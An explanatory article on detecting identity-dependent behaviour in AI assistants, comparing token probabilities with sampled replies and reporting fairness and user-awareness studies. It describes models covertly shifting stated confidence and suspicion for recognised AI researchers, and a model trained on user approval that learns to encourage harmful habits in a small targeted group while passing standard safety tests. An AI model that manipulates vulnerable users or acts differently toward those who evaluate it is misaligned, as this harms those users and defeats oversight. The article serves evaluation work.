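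Suppose Anna and Bogdan each ask the assistant whether they may release software on a Friday. For Anna, 60% of the reasoning texts lead to "yes", and for Bogdan 40% do. After each text, the probability of "yes" is either 0.99 or 0.01. The true probability of "yes" is then 0.598 for Anna and 0.402 for Bogdan. If the engineer sampled one reasoning text for each of them and read the probability after it, she would find a gap of either zero or 0.98. To estimate the true gap, she has to average over many reasoning texts for each user.

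If the service doesn't return logprobs, an investigator can count how often each final answer appears instead. Researchers have used the same method on whole replies to study the effect of changing the user.

### Replaying chats with a different stored name

ChatGPT can store facts about its users for later conversations, most commonly their names. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, replayed the first messages of real chats with different names stored in that memory. Only the name changed, so the study probes the user field by measuring whole replies.

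One test message was "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can mean electrical and computer engineering or early childhood education. When the stored name was Anthony, ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time. When it was Ashley, the replies were split about evenly between the two meanings.

Because replies vary by chance, a single pair shows little. If both names produced education projects half of the time, a quarter of random pairs would still give education to Ashley and engineering to Anthony. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of pairs with the opposite pattern. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of education projects for Ashley and Anthony. The net rate is

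$$p_A(1 - p_B) - p_B(1 - p_A) = p_A - p_B$$

When a reply can have only two meanings, comparing sampled pairs therefore estimates the same difference in probability that the engineer calculates from logprobs, which here is about 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45.

Large differences like this one were rare. A second model, GPT-4o, judged whether pairs of replies showed a harmful stereotype. Averaged over the tasks in each area, such as employment or health, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was well below 1%. The rate was highest for story writing and for GPT-3.5, the oldest of the six models. In 100,000 chats with GPT-4o mini, the researchers found no significant difference in the quality of replies between groups of names. GPT-4o's judgments of gender stereotypes correlated well with those of human raters (0.86), but the correlation was only 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users, so the results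 for race are less certain.

A first-token probe could easily have missed the two meanings of "ece", since both kinds of reply can open with "Here are five simple projects". The engineer could first sample some replies to find where the two kinds diverge. She could then start the reply with "Here are five simple projects for" and compare the probabilities of "electrical" and "early" as the next word for many more names.

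Eloundou and colleagues also note that changing only the name can't detect a model's responses to a group's usual topics or writing style.

### Identities that a model recognises

The names in that study represented groups. In *User awareness in frontier models* (August 2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested specific people. They gave Claude models 280 identities, 70 in each of four groups: well-known people in AI, invented colleagues at the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the general public. The identity appeared in an e-mail address, a folder name and a short memory file in Claude Code, a program for software work. None of the tasks depended on who the user was:

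| Task | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Choose an action in an ethical dilemma | The model's stated confidence that it would really act that way |
| Look at a very hard exam question | Its estimate of the chance that it could solve the question |
| Grade an assistant's reply | The grade from 1 to 10 |
| Respond to a request that might be harmful | Refusal, substantive help and suspicion towards the user |

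The researchers gave the model the same 100 or so items per task for every identity and sampled one reply to each. They subtracted the average for the general public, so a shift of zero means the model treated someone like an ordinary user. For the well-known AI people, stated confidence in the dilemmas fell by 1.4 percentage points on average, the estimated chance of solving hard questions fell by 1.5 points, and grades fell by 0.11. Invented people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so part of the effect comes from the employer.

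A few individuals had much larger effects. Confidence fell by 5.0 points for Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic. That is nearly eight times the standard deviation of ordinary users' averages, which was about 0.63 points and combined sampling noise of 0.45 with lasting differences of 0.44. On the possibly harmful requests, the model showed suspicion towards her 7.3 points less often and towards the linguist Emily Bender 14 points more often. Those figures are less certain because sampling noise alone gives each user's suspicion rate a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The refusal rate hardly changed on average. The researchers stress that the shifts are not evidence about the people themselves.

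The average number a model states can shift slightly while its most probable answer stays the same. Suppose a model gives "85%" a probability of 0.9 and "80%" a probability of 0.1 for Bogdan, but 0.6 and 0.4 for Anna. The top answer is 85% for both, but the averages weighted by probability are 84.5% for Bogdan and 83.0% for Anna. The engineer could calculate these averages from a few requests with logprobs, but she needs many items per user if she has only single replies.

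The user's identity also affected whether the model reasoned. It reasoned about 19% of the possibly harmful requests from the general public and 51% of those from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. When the researchers switched reasoning off, the famous AI people's effect on confidence was 80–83% as large. Describing an unknown user as someone who tests Claude for misaligned behaviour lowered confidence by 3.8 points with reasoning on, but by only 1.7 with it off. A probe without reasoning would therefore have measured most of the first effect but less than half of the second.

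Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the effect either. It mentioned who the user was in only 118 of the main experiment's 14,066 trials, although the researchers could see only summaries of these models' reasoning.

To test other models, Zhong and colleagues compared Askell with two ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her name and address lowered stated confidence in 22 of them, significantly in 16, and raised it significantly in none. When they ran all 280 identities on another company's model, GLM-5.2, the average shifts were similar but the ranking of people was different, so a list of the most affected people applies only to the model it came from. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky came first on GLM-5.2 and Askell 45th. An invented person with the address of a safety organisation came second, having ranked 37th with Claude.

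The researchers chose the four tasks after a small pilot and dropped those that showed no effect, mostly tasks with clearer right answers, so the four are not a random sample of what people do with these models. The study shows that a recognised identity can change replies to fixed prompts, but not how often this happens in ordinary use or whether the model does worse work for anyone.

### Harm aimed at two users in a hundred

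Nobody seems to have trained Claude to respond differently to particular researchers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how a company could unintentionally train a model to target some of its users. They trained Llama 3 8B on approval from simulated users, which stood in for the thumbs up or down that people give a chatbot. In one setting, the simulated users asked a therapy assistant about problems such as gambling, drinking or smoking.

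Most simulated users approved of sound advice. A minority, which the researchers call gameable, approved when the assistant encouraged their harmful habits. Notes in the prompt gave each user's name, age, job, history and character traits. For gameable users, the traits suggested someone gullible or too dependent on the assistant. The model could get the most approval only by giving the two kinds of user different advice, so training made its advice depend on the traits. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged their harmful habits and gave the others appropriate advice.

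An average over users can hide a large change that affects only a few of them. Suppose the probability of harmful advice rises from 0.01 to 0.90 for 2% of users and stays at 0.01 for everyone else. The average rises only to 0.028. A test with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including none of the affected users.

Another problem with standard safety tests is that their prompts contain no notes about the user. The trained model scored the same as the original on tests of flattery and toxic language. More questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because none would contain the user traits that trigger the harmful advice.

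### What a probe would need to find it

Changing "Anna" to "Bogdan" would reveal no difference in this model's behaviour if the rest of the notes stayed the same, since the advice depends on the traits. The engineer would have to put whole profiles in the user field, in the format used in training. The template would also need to include a request where harmful advice had earned approval, because the same profile followed by a question about the weather might produce an ordinary reply.

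She would also need to draw at least 149 profiles at random to have a 95% chance of including someone from a group that makes up 2% of users, because $0.98^{149}$ is just under 0.05. She should then look at the most extreme results instead of the average, and measure those users again with new requests. Running the same profiles through the model from before the feedback training would show whether that training caused the difference.

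The trait that affects the model's behaviour may be one that nobody would think to vary. In a follow-up where half of the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues wrote notes that differed only in hints about the user's favourite colour, such as a lucky red armband or a blue stress ball. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than when the notes suggested gullibility. With real profiles, the engineer could start from one that produces harmful advice and remove one detail at a time until the advice changes.

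In another version of the experiment, both kinds of user started with identical prompts, so the model could tell them apart only from what they wrote during the conversation. It still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users, compared with 20% for the others. Changing the user field would not be enough to detect this behaviour, and a probe of the first reply would find no difference because the prompts are the same at that point. The engineer would need whole conversations with realistic or simulated users of both kinds.

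She could group real users by how often they gave a thumbs up and compare the advice each group received, but she would need access to the company's records. Williams and colleagues likewise point out that only the developer can check replies to the prompts used in training.

### Small shifts and long interactions

If the software always picks the most probable token, a shift in probability affects the output only when it changes which token ranks first. When there are only two options, raising "email" from 0.49 to 0.51 changes every reply. The gender swaps in the occupation test mostly moved the log-odds without changing the answer. If the software samples, even an increase of 1 percentage point changes about 1,000 of 100,000 replies, though no single user would notice it.

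Small differences can also add up when a model works as an agent over many steps. Suppose that at each step it has a 1% chance of deleting a file when working for Anna and a 2% chance when working for Bogdan, independently of earlier steps. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one deletion is 18% for Anna and 33% for Bogdan. In practice the steps aren't independent, because each action changes the prompt for the next one. The difference could grow faster than this, or disappear when the agent checks its work, so the engineer has to run the whole task to find out.

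A finding of no difference in the probabilities also applies only to the current version of the model. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had models judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Classifiers trained on the hidden states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Adding 2,000 labelled examples to the fine-tuning data changed the answers considerably but changed little in what the classifiers could recover from the texts. A model could similarly hold information about Anna that doesn't affect its replies until a later round of training, so the engineer should repeat the probe after each update.

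### Choosing between probabilities and sampled replies

Probabilities are enough when the token itself is the behaviour, as with an action in the log or a command that an agent carries out without reasoning first. They need far fewer requests. This table gives roughly how many sampled replies per user the engineer would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level:

| Probabilities for two users | Replies needed per user |
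|---|---|
| 0.24 and 0.03 | 40 |
| 0.52 and 0.61 | 470 |
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 2,300 |

A researcher who uses a fixed set of short answers should first check their probabilities against perhaps 100 written replies for each of several users. The check has to cover different users because the mismatch between probabilities and replies may depend on the user's name. If the assistant refuses Bogdan more often than Anna, the first token's probabilities could predict its replies to Anna well but its replies to Bogdan badly.

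When the assistant reasons, uses tools or writes long replies, sampled replies have to be the main evidence. They should come from the settings people actually use, including stored notes and any earlier conversation. The person or model that classifies them must not see which user each reply was for. Zhong and colleagues used a model and compared its labels with a person's blind labels on 25 replies. The two agreed on refusals 96% of the time and on suspicion 92% of the time.

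With hundreds of users, the engineer can use probabilities to screen everyone, then sample full replies only for the users with the largest shifts and a random selection of the rest. This takes less computation than sampling replies for everyone. If she sampled replies only for the users with the largest shifts, she would learn how often a shift has no effect on the replies, but she would miss users whose replies differ even though their first-token probabilities look ordinary.
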